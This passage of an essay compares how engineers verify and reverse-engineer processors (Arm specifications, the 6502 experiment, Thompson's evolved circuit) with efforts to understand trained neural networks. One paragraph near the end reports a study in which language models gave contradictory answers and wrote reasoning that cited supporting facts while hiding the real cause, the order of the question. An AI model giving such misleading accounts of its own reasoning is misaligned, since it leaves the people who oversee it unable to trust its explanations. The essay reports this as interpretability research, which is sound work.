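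The description of the instruction set has to be precise enough for a computer to use, and Arm spent five years making it so. Reid describes how Arm turned the informal code in its manuals into a language that a computer could run, starting from more than 6,000 pages and 50,000 lines. Some rules existed only in English, scattered through the document. Even the most basic step, fetching an instruction, executing it and moving on to the next, had no formal description.

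One of Arm's tests failed when Reid ran it on the new specification. The manual's code and its English text disagreed. The test had originally agreed with the code, but somebody had changed it to match Arm's reference simulator, which followed the English. The architects then explained that the code was right. Reid concludes that Arm's true requirements were spread across its tests, simulator and processors as well as the official document. When two of these disagreed, only the architects could settle the matter.

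An executable specification describes what a processor does, but not what it must never do. Reid therefore took general rules from the English text, many of them about security, and used a solver to test the specification against them in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification* (2017). This revealed 12 errors in a specification that Arm had already tested thoroughly. Reid counts two of these as security errors in *Who guards the guards?* (2017). In the simplest configuration, the solver proved 36 of 38 invariants and 21 of 23 other properties. It ran out of time on two invariants and one property. Another property failed because either the specification was wrong or Reid had written the property incorrectly. The unfinished invariants mattered most, since the other proofs assumed them.

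Specifications still need corrections. Arm (2025) publishes a list of known issues in its reference manual, much like a chip's errata list. Alglave's *Introducing "The Architecture Speaks"* (2026) gives the manual's length as about 17,000 pages and says that much of the definition is still in English prose. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) wrote a formal description of 3,155 x86 instruction variants and, while testing it, found errors in the official manual. Intel was working on its own formal specification in 2025, according to Intel Labs' *Forthcoming language changes* (2025).

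### How often the first chips work

Despite these methods, most chip projects still need more than one attempt at manufacture. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), based on a survey carried out with Wilson Research Group, covered 320 people working on chips with fixed circuits and 284 working on FPGAs. In the first group, only 5 per cent reported first-silicon success, meaning that they needed no second manufacturing attempt. The figure for 2024 was 14.4 per cent.

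The organisers recruited participants for both surveys in the same way. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that they used industry mailing lists until 2022 and have used a company that supplies survey participants since 2024. The fall from 14.4 to 5 per cent is therefore easier to interpret than comparisons with earlier years. Siemens EDA's *2024 Wilson Research Group IC/ASIC functional verification trend report* (2024) called that year's rate the lowest in two decades, but that comparison includes surveys from before the change in recruitment. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 also has weaknesses. Many participants skipped certain questions in 2024, and even if all 320 participants answered the relevant question in 2026, 5 per cent is only 16 people.

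Harry Foster, who leads verification science at Siemens, suspects the errors increasingly come from interactions between hardware, software, power and security. But he warns that the study doesn't show that any of these caused the fall. Siemens EDA's *Industry Data and Surveys* describes the survey as independent of vendors, but Siemens commissions it and sells verification tools, so it benefits if readers conclude that verification is getting harder.

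A second manufacturing attempt also doesn't mean that buyers get faulty chips. Engineers expect to find errors in the first samples, which run about a billion times faster than a simulation of the whole chip. Even the best cluster in Intel's Core i7 still had three errors at that stage. The survey covers many kinds of chip besides processors, and it measures how much engineers miss before manufacture, not before sale.

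AI is now a common part of this work, but usually a small one. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 per cent of participants report using it beyond trials, and 9.0 per cent report having integrated it broadly. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8 per cent aren't all using language models. Participants use AI mainly to find the causes of errors, write tests and analyse coverage. The main obstacles were fitting it into existing tools, getting suitable data, and trusting or explaining the results. Arm has released an experimental chatbot that answers questions about its 17,000-page manual, and Alglave tells users to check its answers against the text.

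AI systems can also write the design, the tests and the proofs together, as one did in the Redwood project. This saves a lot of work, but it carries the same risk as the material Intel reused from an earlier project. If the system gets a requirement wrong, the same mistake can end up in both the design and the specification, and the proof will still succeed.

### Verified and understood

One could argue that verification makes understanding unnecessary. If a proof shows that an adder always gives the right sum, its users don't need to know how it works. The five-instruction error at Arm partly supports this view, since the model checker did something that would otherwise have required an expert on that processor. Reid and colleagues report that junior engineers did most of the work in these trials, supervised by experts in formal verification.

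But a proof doesn't have to explain why a design works. The algebra for the simple adder does: each carry leaves one column and enters the next with the same value. A solver can also prove that the adder works, by searching for a pair of numbers that gives a wrong sum and showing that there isn't one. Reid calls such tools black boxes. When a property is false, they produce an example that an engineer can investigate, but when it is true, the engineer may get little more than a "yes". The solver would give the same "yes" for a circuit that no person could follow, as long as it always added correctly.

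Large proofs also take a lot of understanding to produce. The Core i7 proofs depended on an invariant with about 800 parts that people had to write, and Kaivola and colleagues call finding such facts "something of a black art". At Arm, engineers worked extensively with the designers to write between 1,000 and 4,600 lines of code for each processor, relating its internal signals to the registers in the manual. These engineers learned much about why the processors worked. Their colleagues could then rely on the results without learning any of it, so the proofs reduced the number of people who had to understand each part.

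Somebody also has to know what to prove. After Spectre, Bar Kama and Kaivola used Intel's symbolic simulation tools to look for data leaks in the execution cluster, the part of the processor that Intel had been proving correct for years. They found potential leaks that nobody had known about. The earlier proofs could all have been right, because they showed that each operation gave the correct result, which a leak doesn't change.

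## Explaining a finished chip from measurements

Engineers who verify a processor have its code, its specification and colleagues who can explain both. A security researcher, a competitor or a collector of old computers may have only the chip. They can run programs on it, measure it, photograph it or deliberately damage it, and try to work out the design from the results. Some have succeeded, while others have explained very little despite collecting enormous amounts of data from a simple chip.

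### A broken radio

Biologists have no design documents for the cells they study. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined how well their methods would work on an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. He chose a radio because engineers know how radios work, and a school mathematics teacher had once advised him to test a method on a problem whose solution he already knew.

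Lazebnik's biologists buy many identical working radios, open them and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time. One researcher finds that removing a certain wire stops the music, and traces the wire to a long extendable metal object, which is named the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that the radio works without this object but needs another made of graphite, which is named the Really Important Component. The two sides argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which one the radio needs. An engineer would probably have recognised these parts as two aerials and a waveband switch.

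Lazebnik then says all this information would help the biologists repair a radio with a burnt-out part, because they could see that a red part had turned black and replace it. It wouldn't help if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because a badly tuned part looks the same as a well-tuned one and has the same connections. He thinks a trained repairman could fix the radio in both cases, and attributes the difference to the language engineers use. A circuit diagram gives the values that matter, such as the capacity of each capacitor, in a standard notation. Anyone who has learned the notation can recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen.

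He did all this only in his imagination. His own radio stayed broken, partly, he admits, because he had lost its diagram.

### An experiment on the 6502

Jonas and Kording carried out a real version of the test, posting their results online in 2016 and in a journal in 2017. They applied the standard data-analysis methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, which has 3,510 switching transistors. They treated each of three Atari games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as a behaviour of the chip, the way they might treat running or feeding in an animal.

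The simulation ran about 1,000 clock ticks per second, roughly a thousandth of the real chip's speed, and had no joystick, so nobody played the games. The chip only started each game and produced a little over 250 frames. But Jonas and Kording had data that no neuroscientist has ever had. They could record every transistor at every moment without error and repeat any experiment exactly.

Jonas and Kording also stated in advance what a satisfying explanation would contain. It would trace an instruction through the chip's modules and divide each module into smaller circuits, down to the transistors, so that each level explains the one above. When they write that people understand this chip "at all levels", they mean that such a description exists. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas says people understand the system because they designed everything in it, from the transistors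 to the software. That isn't enough by itself, since people also designed the processors whose leaks went unnoticed for 22 years. A better reason, given in Jonas and Kording's paper, is that they can name every module on the 6502, point to its area of silicon and say how its outputs depend on its inputs.

They then checked how much of this description each method could recover.

### What each method found

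Jonas and Kording began with the wiring. For their earlier paper *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), they wrote a program that sorts nerve cells into types by their connections, and tried it on the part of the 6502 that contains the registers X, Y and S. The program uses the distance between transistors and which of their terminals are joined to find groups whose members connect to other groups in similar ways. One group consisted of clocked transistors, which store bits. Two others were mostly inverters, gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and vice versa. Another controlled how the registers exchanged data with a bus, a set of wires that several modules share.

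A chip designer would recognise these groups, so the program had found real structure in the chip. But Jonas and Kording could say what each group did only because they had the original schematics. Someone without the schematics would have known where each group was but not what it did.

Next they damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Neuroscientists similarly study how an injury to part of the brain affects behaviour.

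| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The 186 transistors in the second row belong to circuits such as adders, which do the same thing for every program. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to conclude that each is specialised for one game, or that some are "Donkey Kong transistors". If *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that uses a certain instruction before its first frame, every transistor that only this instruction needs will seem specific to *Donkey Kong*. Testing a fourth game could change the result.

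The 1,565 harmless cases are also easy to misread. These transistors make up 45 per cent of the chip, and the designers presumably included them for a reason. Damage to one of the 6502's NAND gates, for example, can go unnoticed. If one of the gate's two transistors is stuck on, the gate still gives the right output for three of the four combinations of inputs, so a game can start normally if the fourth never occurs at a moment when it matters.

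Neuroscientists also look for cells that are "tuned" to something, such as cells that become active when an animal sees a line at a particular angle. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the pixel the game had most recently displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five shown in the paper had no direct role in setting it. They suggest that the pattern came from differences between stages of the game. For example, if a game shows a dark screen during setup, any transistor that switches on often during that stage will appear tuned to dark pixels.

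The transistors also looked less connected than they were, because most pairs showed little or no correlation. But when Jonas and Kording examined 64 transistors together, the number that switched at the same time was very different from what independent switching would produce. Researchers have found the same combination of weakly correlated pairs and strongly correlated groups in nerve cells, and often hope it will reveal how the cells interact. In the 6502, very simple interactions produced this pattern, but the pattern didn't reveal what those interactions were.

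To imitate instruments that record from a whole region of the brain, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over areas of the chip. The averages looked a lot like real brain signals. Different regions had their own rhythms, and the signal weakened with frequency roughly as it does in brains, a pattern that some scientists take as evidence of a special kind of self-organisation. In the 6502, these rhythms are by-products of the chip's ordinary work. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks at particular frequencies.

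They then used the regional averages to look for cause and effect with a method called Granger causality. To test whether the decoder affects the registers, for example, a researcher predicts the registers' next activity from their own past, then predicts it again from their past and the decoder's. If the second prediction is better, the decoder "Granger-causes" the registers' activity. Jonas and Kording could compare the results with the true design:

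| Result | True design |
|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero | Correct |
| The registers affect the accumulator, the register that receives the ALU's results | Correct |
| Two parts of the decoder influence each other in *Donkey Kong* | Wrong, because they decode independently |
| The accumulator doesn't affect the other registers in *Pitfall* | Wrong, because it does |

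Granger causality measures whether one signal helps predict another, which can happen even when neither influences the other. If one circuit drives two others, one slightly earlier than the other, the earlier one helps predict the later one even if no signal passes between them. The method can account for the circuit driving them both only if the researcher has recorded it. Two of these four results are right, but a researcher without the chip's design couldn't have told which ones.

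The last method used all the transistors at once. Jonas and Kording took 100,000 time steps and described the activity x<sub>i</sub>(t) of each transistor as a mixture of six shared patterns:

x<sub>i</sub>(t) ≈ w<sub>i1</sub>h<sub>1</sub>(t) + w<sub>i2</sub>h<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + w<sub>i6</sub>h<sub>6</sub>(t)

Each pattern h<sub>k</sub> is a curve over time, and each weight w<sub>ik</sub> measures how strongly transistor i follows it. Neither the weights nor the values in the patterns can be negative. Jonas and Kording tried different numbers of patterns and chose six because the results were easiest to interpret. Using six patterns reduces 351 million measurements to about 621,000 numbers.

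Two of the six patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, and finding them was the study's best result. But Jonas and Kording identified them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Knowing that a chip has a clock and uses memory also does little to explain how it runs a program.

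### Was the test fair?

Many neuroscientists thought the paper attacked a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some in the audience said they had thought of the same experiment years earlier, and others said he was taking the analogy much too far. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?* (2017) argues that games are a poor way to probe a processor because a game is software, a separate layer on top of a machine that can run any program. Damaging transistors to learn about *Donkey Kong* therefore confuses the two layers, like damaging someone's brain to find out how they play the game instead of looking for the loss of more basic abilities such as sight or movement. The post suggests testing the chip's general computing functions.

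A program that only added 5 and 3 would be a much better probe than a game. If damaging one transistor changed the answer from 8 to 10 and affected nothing else, the transistor would very likely belong to the second column of the adder from the right. Jonas and Kording largely concede this, writing that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated one operation or if they had controlled the exact code it ran. They used games because neuroscientists face the same problem: almost everything an animal does involves many functions at once, and nobody can make a brain do only addition. That is a good defence of the comparison with neuroscience, but using games also means that the experiment underestimates what lesions can reveal about a chip.

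Lesions can also mislead when one part can do another's job. Suppose either of two wires can light a lamp. Cutting either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who cuts one at a time will conclude that the lamp needs neither. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found similar errors in a network of only a few units that a computer had evolved to play *Space Invaders*. Removing unit 0 with all its 11 connections hardly changed the score, but removing just its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection.

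Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average difference a part makes when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts. With the lamp, whichever wire is added first lights it and the other makes no difference, so each wire gets a value of one half. By this measure unit 0 was the most important in the network. A complete calculation for the 6502 would cover 2<sup>3510</sup> combinations, a number with 1,057 digits, so a researcher would have to sample them, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did. The Shapley values would only rank the transistors by importance, and someone would still have to find out what the important ones do.

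The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected in Science News that a brain is not a processor. In a brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". Its connections change whenever it learns, other circuits can take over from damaged ones, and evolution shaped it over millions of years. Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences but reply that brains and processors both consist of many small units arranged in specialised modules. They add that several of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time, and is accessible to an experimenter in every part. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains, which are harder to understand.

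That reply doesn't settle the matter. A method could suit brains particularly well, and the blog post points out that damage to one region of the brain often causes one specific loss, which didn't happen in the 6502. But Sejnowski's objection concerns what the experiment implies about brains, not its result for chips. Even with complete recordings, several respected methods failed to recover a design that undergraduates can learn.

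Other critics blamed the choice of methods. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), an online question session with both researchers, Jonas recalled that some people told him the paper only showed he was a bad experimentalist. Many others, he said, agreed with his criticism of every method except the one they used themselves.

Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes a method that Jonas and Kording didn't try. An experimenter would vary the voltages on a single transistor to learn what it does, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, then with a small circuit such as an adder, and so on up to the whole chip. This should work on the 6502. A one-bit adder has three inputs, so eight measurements give its whole truth table. The chip's 8-bit adder takes two 8-bit numbers and a carry, and a computer could test all 131,072 combinations.

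However, the experimenter has to decide which transistors to test together. The adder on its own behaves simply, but a group containing half the adder and part of a register may have dozens of inputs, and its response will also depend on what the register stored earlier. Benster adds that nobody knows whether brains have modules that could be tested this way. For the 6502, the wiring diagram and general knowledge of computers would help an experimenter find the boundaries between modules.

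Jonas and Kording similarly explain their own failure by saying that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) goes further, arguing that the 6502 study had all the data it needed but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs.

Kording has since got better results from the same chip. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) forced transistors into a different state one at a time and recorded which others changed within half a clock tick. They couldn't get this from the wiring diagram, which shows which transistors are connected but not which way an influence runs. In the first stretch of the simulation, they found influences in only about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors. They then trained a neural network on one half of the chip to recognise these pairs from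 ordinary recordings alone. When tested on the other half, it did much better than Granger causality and two other standard methods.

So part of the earlier failure came from a weak method, as the critics had said. But the new method first needed thousands of examples with known answers, which came from experiments on the same chip. It also produces only a list of which transistors affect which others, while an engineer would want to know that a particular group of them adds numbers.

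### Reading the chip from photographs

Jonas and Kording used a simulation built by Visual6502, a group that had explained a finished chip by reconstructing the processor without its maker's design files. As Jonas and Kording describe it, the group dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under ordinary light microscopes, and combined 72 overlapping images into one 342-million-pixel picture. Software and people then traced the layers of metal and silicon, marked each transistor the layers formed, and followed the wires between the transistors.

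The 6502 also has a second type of transistor, which pulls the outputs of gates towards the supply voltage. The group couldn't photograph the layer that distinguishes these transistors, so it worked out from the wiring where 1,018 of them had to be. An engineer can tell where one is missing because gates of that period need them, but someone who had never seen a logic gate would have had no reason to suspect that they were there.

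The reconstruction ran the original games, which is strong evidence that the wiring is right, because a few thousand transistors with the wrong connections would be unlikely to display *Space Invaders*. But a working wiring diagram doesn't by itself explain the chip. Jonas and Kording had the same diagram and learned little from it with their methods. To identify the parts, people also used what they knew about processors in general and about this one's published instruction set. Someone who knows that the chip must have an instruction to add can look for eight similar columns with a carry between them. Similarly, Shirriff could read the Pentium's division table from its circuit because he knew how that method of division works.

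Photographs are much less useful for current chips. The smallest features of the 6502 were several thousandths of a millimetre across, large enough to see with a light microscope. A modern transistor is smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so a researcher needs an electron microscope or X-rays. The researcher also has to examine many layers of wiring above billions of transistors.

### Timing instructions

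Anyone can learn a lot about a modern processor without opening it, by writing small programs and timing them. The programmer Agner Fog has published tables of such measurements for decades. In 2019 Andreas Abel and Jan Reineke of Saarland University described an automatic system that measures thousands of variants of x86 instructions on successive generations of Intel processors.

The method is to time programs that differ in only one respect. Suppose a program performs 1,000 multiplications, each needing the result of the one before. On Intel's Skylake processors from 2015, this takes about 3,000 ticks, so a multiplication takes three ticks from start to finish. If the 1,000 multiplications don't depend on one another, they take only about 1,000 ticks. The core must therefore be able to start a new multiplication on every tick, before the previous two have finished. The natural explanation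 is a single multiplier with a three-stage pipeline.

With additions, the same two programs take about 1,000 and 250 ticks, so an addition takes one tick and the core can do four at once.

| 1,000 operations on Skylake | Each needs the previous result | All independent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | About 3,000 ticks | About 1,000 ticks | One multiplier with three stages |
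| Additions | About 1,000 ticks | About 250 ticks | Four adders |

Another experiment, which mixes 1,000 independent multiplications with 1,000 independent copies of some other instruction, shows whether the two share a circuit. If both need the multiplier, the program takes about 2,000 ticks. If the other instruction can use a different circuit, the two overlap and the program takes less time. An outsider can repeat this with many combinations to work out how many execution circuits a core has and which operations each can perform. Intel's processors have counters that record how many operations each group of circuits has carried out, which makes this easier.

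Abel and Reineke found errors in a timing tool that Intel had released. Compiler writers use measurements like theirs to decide how to order a program's instructions. Rüegge and colleagues also relied on careful measurement to find the flaw in Intel's branch predictors, since Intel doesn't publish their design.

These experimenters had far less data than Jonas and Kording, who recorded every transistor. But unlike Jonas and Kording, they could control exactly which instructions ran, and they had a theory of what to look for, because textbooks explain pipelines and execution circuits. Huang suggests in *How is your brain like a microprocessor?* that neuroscientists could learn from people who investigate undocumented chips and instruction sets. Control over instructions would be hard to reproduce in a brain, but experiments that change only one thing might be easier to copy.

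Timing experiments explain only part of a processor. They can show that a core has one three-stage multiplier, but several different arrangements of gates would give the same timings. They also reveal only what somebody thinks to test. An error that occurs only when a change of power state coincides with an unusual sequence of instructions would probably never appear in these experiments.

### A circuit without modules

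The 6502 and Intel's processors contain modules that researchers can find. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, produced a circuit without such modules. It was very hard to explain even though it was tiny.

Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. He used an FPGA, a rewirable chip, and limited the circuit to a corner of 10 by 10 logic cells with no clock. An engineer would normally count clock ticks between the peaks of the wave, but a clock and a counter would have taken far more than 100 cells. Simply passing the signal through a chain of cells would not delay it for long enough either. Each cell adds a few billionths of a second, so all 100 would add less than a microsecond, while half a wave of the 10 kHz tone lasts 50 microseconds.

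Thompson used a selection process to produce the design. A computer generated 50 random configurations, loaded each onto the real chip, played it both tones and scored how well its output separated them. It then combined and slightly altered the best configurations to make another 50. After a few thousand generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly. "I haven't the faintest idea how the circuit works," Thompson said, according to an article quoted in a 2016 MetaFilter discussion of the 6502 experiment.

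Thompson began with something close to a lesion study, fixing cells at a constant output, and found that the circuit needed fewer than 40 of the 100. Their wires formed a tangle of feedback loops. A few of the necessary cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suggested that they might influence their neighbours through the power supply wires or through electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also got worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip or when the temperature changed by more than a few degrees, so it was evidently using physical properties of one particular piece of silicon.

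Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a partial explanation in 1999. The circuit responds to how long the input stays high, which is 500 microseconds for the lower tone and 50 for the higher one. Its output settles within a fraction of a microsecond after the input drops, as signals run briefly around the loops. Thompson and Layzell could follow this last step quite well. But while the input was high, the cells showed no activity that could be measuring the length of the pulse, and the two researchers couldn't fully establish which physical effect kept track of the time.

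An engineer studying the 6502 can ignore such effects because its designers made sure they wouldn't matter. The clock gives each signal time to settle, so the engineer can treat voltages as 0s and 1s, ignore the exact delays, and study the gates as a separate layer. Thompson's process selected circuits only for producing the right output. Nothing in it kept cells from affecting their neighbours or favoured circuits that could still be understood in 0s and 1s. The interactions between distant parts of the design, and between its logic and its physics, were too strong for it to be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

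Thompson's circuit is a single, unusual example, and the comparison with the 6502 isn't exact. Each FPGA cell contains many transistors, so the difference in size is smaller than 100 cells against 3,510 transistors suggests. Many people have also spent years studying the 6502, while few have studied Thompson's circuit. But size and missing data are unlikely to explain why his circuit is hard to understand. Thompson had the complete configuration of the 100 cells from the start, and it takes up only 1,800 bits, the same as 225 characters of text.

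## Comparing processors with neural networks

Nobody designed the parts of Thompson's tone detector, and the much larger neural networks behind current AI systems are made in a similar way. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the total is −2 and the unit outputs 0. People choose the architecture (the number of units and how they connect), but training sets the weights, and nobody decides what a particular weight is for. A training program starts with random weights, runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.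 For a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, most examples are passages of text, and the task is to predict the next word. Training can involve trillions of words.

It is close to true that no single person fully understands a modern processor, but a logic designer who doesn't know how the cache works can usually read its code or ask the engineer who wrote it. People who worry that neural networks aren't understood are sometimes told that this is not unusual, because banks and hospitals rely on processors that nobody fully understands either. That conclusion follows only if the same kind of knowledge is missing in both cases.

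Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, took the opposite view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), calling the lack of understanding of AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

### An argument about laptops

In March 2020 two AI safety researchers, Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah, argued online about a similar comparison. Filan had proposed that developers should examine a trained network and determine whether it was dangerous before using it. This would require mechanistic understanding, which means knowing a system's parts, what each part does and how the parts together produce the system's behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) takes its version of this idea from Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who define a mechanism by its parts, their operations and their organisation.

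Shah thought this would be incredibly difficult. He had a lot of training in computer science and still didn't think he understood a laptop mechanistically. Yet a laptop should be an easy case because, unlike with neural networks, people designed it to be understandable, humanity as a whole knows how it works, and there are good textbooks.

Filan replied that only the developers had to understand the system, not everyone with relevant training, and that this seemed possible for laptops. Shah said he would be shocked if anybody understood how a laptop loads a website, down to the gates. Filan only required that people understand the intermediate subsystems and how they combine, with some allowance for random errors, and no single person had to understand them all. He thought laptops met that standard for the companies that make them. Shah didn't disagree, and said this was why he wanted to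 stop using the example. He had meant to show that mechanistic understanding is hard, not that one person must have all of it.

Much of the dispute came from ambiguity in "fully understand". Shah had pictured one person who knew everything down to the gates, while Filan meant a company that knew its subsystems. After clearing this up, they agreed about laptops but still disagreed about neural networks.

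Filan wanted developers to find out in advance whether a system could do something harmful. That standard is sensible, but companies don't always meet it even for processors. For example, Intel's engineers understood their subsystems well but still missed Spectre.

Shah also described two ways developers might understand a network. They could train small modules, study each one until they understood it, and combine them into larger ones, which they would then understand much as laptop makers understand laptops. Or they could train the whole network at once and try to explain it afterwards. Shah compared this to explaining a laptop that had fallen from the sky before anyone had made one. He also considered a comparison to nineteenth-century scientists with a laptop, but decided that it overstated the difficulty. He expected the modular method to be less competitive, and developers of large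 language models have mostly trained whole networks.

Shah saw people's limited grasp of laptops as a reason to expect even more trouble with neural networks. Others cite the same fact as reassurance that there is nothing special about networks.

### The price of an explanation

Shah supported his pessimism with a rough calculation. Chris Olah and his colleagues had spent several years studying one image classifier, a network that identifies what a picture shows. Shah guessed that this had taken about ten person-years, which would cost $2.5 million at $250,000 each. Training such a network cost about $50, so understanding it was about 50,000 times as expensive.

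The two costs aren't quite comparable. The $50 covers repeating a known recipe but not the research that produced it, while the $2.5 million is nearly all research. Filan objected that the next network would cost less to study because Olah's group had learned what to look for, and Shah agreed. But Shah also thought the group was only "maybe" close to a mechanistic understanding, so a complete explanation would have cost more.

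The ratio also changes with the size of the network. The classifier had about 7 million weights. If the cost of explaining a network grows in proportion to its number of weights, a language model with 100 billion weights would cost about $36 billion to explain and take about 140,000 person-years. Shah expected the cost to grow faster than that, because he doubted that people could easily recognise a network's modules even if it had any.

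But Filan estimated from published measurements that training costs also rise, with the 1.6th power of the number of weights, so a network with ten times as many weights costs about 40 times as much to train. At that rate the 100-billion-weight model would cost around $220 million to train, and explaining it would cost about 160 times as much as training it, instead of 50,000 times. That is still far more than any developer would be likely to spend, unless most of the work could be automated.

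A processor has no similar ratio, because companies do most of the work of understanding a chip while they design it. The 20 person-years Intel spent on proofs for one part of the Core i7 added to what its designers already knew. Training produces a working network without anyone first having to know how it will work, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Six differences

| | Processor | Trained neural network |
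|---|---|---|
| Known parts | The design files list every transistor and wire, though a single chip can differ from them | Anyone who has the file can read every weight, and all copies are identical |
| Purpose of each part | Engineers can usually trace it to a line of code and a reason | Nobody knows it for most weights |
| Planned modules | Designers give each module a job and an interface | People plan the layers but not the jobs they do |
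| Specification | The instruction set defines the right result for nearly every instruction | Examples, tests and general guidelines cover only part of what the network might have to do |
| Repairing one part | Engineers can often work out what a change will affect | Anyone with the file can change a weight, but it is hard to foresee the effects |
| Someone to ask | Usually the designer, or at least the design documents | Nobody, except the network itself, whose answer may be wrong |

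Networks are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can record every number in a network, repeat a run exactly and change one number at a time, which they can't do with a brain or a modern chip. They can also ignore stray physical effects like those in Thompson's circuit, since the arithmetic alone determines the output. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team trying to reverse-engineer networks, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that people know exactly what happens in a network mathematically but not what it means.

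A bigger difference is whether anyone can explain what the parts are for. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts current networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. According to the page, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant. That may be a little too generous to engineers in general, since Intel's designers had a wrong explanation for the bad entries in the Pentium's division table. But other people could check that explanation, whereas most of the weights in a network have no explanation to check.

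A specification defines how a whole processor should behave. An adder's specification gives the right answer to every possible addition, whereas even a billion training examples don't determine what a neural network should do with the next input. People can still tell whether the network is right about a sum or a chess move. But a request for advice or a summary of a report may have no single right answer, so nobody could write an errata list for the network as AMD does for its processors.

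A demonstration by the research lab Transluce shows how hard it is to repair a network. In 2024 many language models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. The lab had recorded which kinds of text produced strong activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) at each position in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the model answered that 9.11 was bigger, some of the strongest activations were associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

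This was real debugging, and one of the page's writers praised it. But *If Anyone Builds It* also points out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. Intel's engineers could show that correcting the Pentium's table would harm no other division, but suppressing everything to do with dates would presumably make the model worse at answering questions about dates.

Asking the network doesn't reliably help either. Nanda described a study in which researchers asked models to compare two things, such as the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium, then asked again with the order reversed. Some of the answers contradicted each other, but the models' written reasoning cited facts that supported each answer and never mentioned the order. An engineer can also misremember why a circuit is there, but colleagues and design documents provide a check.

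Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is "unprecedented" is still too strong for technology in general. Companies sold aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and people brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive. Amodei himself compares training a network to growing a plant, and mentions economies and snowflakes as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. The claim is more plausible if limited to machines built to process information. Weizenbaum complained in 1976 that nobody understood many large programs, but a programmer had written each piece for a reason. Thompson's circuit is a closer precedent, but nobody depended on it.

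### The lost program

A more useful comparison comes from Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). Olah compares interpretability, the research that tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs, with the work of someone who has a compiled program but not its source code. The main correspondences are these:

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
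|---|---|
| The compiled program | The weights |
| The processor that runs it | The architecture |
| The contents of memory during a run | The activations |
| A variable | A unit, or a combination of units |

A processor corresponds to a neural network's architecture, and a program corresponds to its weights. People designed the architecture, and a student can learn what it does from a textbook, probably more easily than they can learn how an out-of-order processor works. The weights are the poorly understood part. It is therefore fairer to compare a trained network with a huge program whose source code nobody has ever seen than with a processor, even if nobody fully understands a processor either.

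Olah observes that a program has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by listing its output for each one, but its instructions are a finite description of everything it does. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does. Olah therefore expects explaining a network to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large program, but doesn't think the network's size alone makes it impossible.

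The next step is to find the variables. A reader can learn little from an instruction such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what x and y stand for. Someone with only the compiled program has to work out which areas of memory belong together and what each area represents. In a neural network, the natural candidates for variables are the individual units. Some units respond to one recognisable thing, such as cars, but many respond to several unrelated things.

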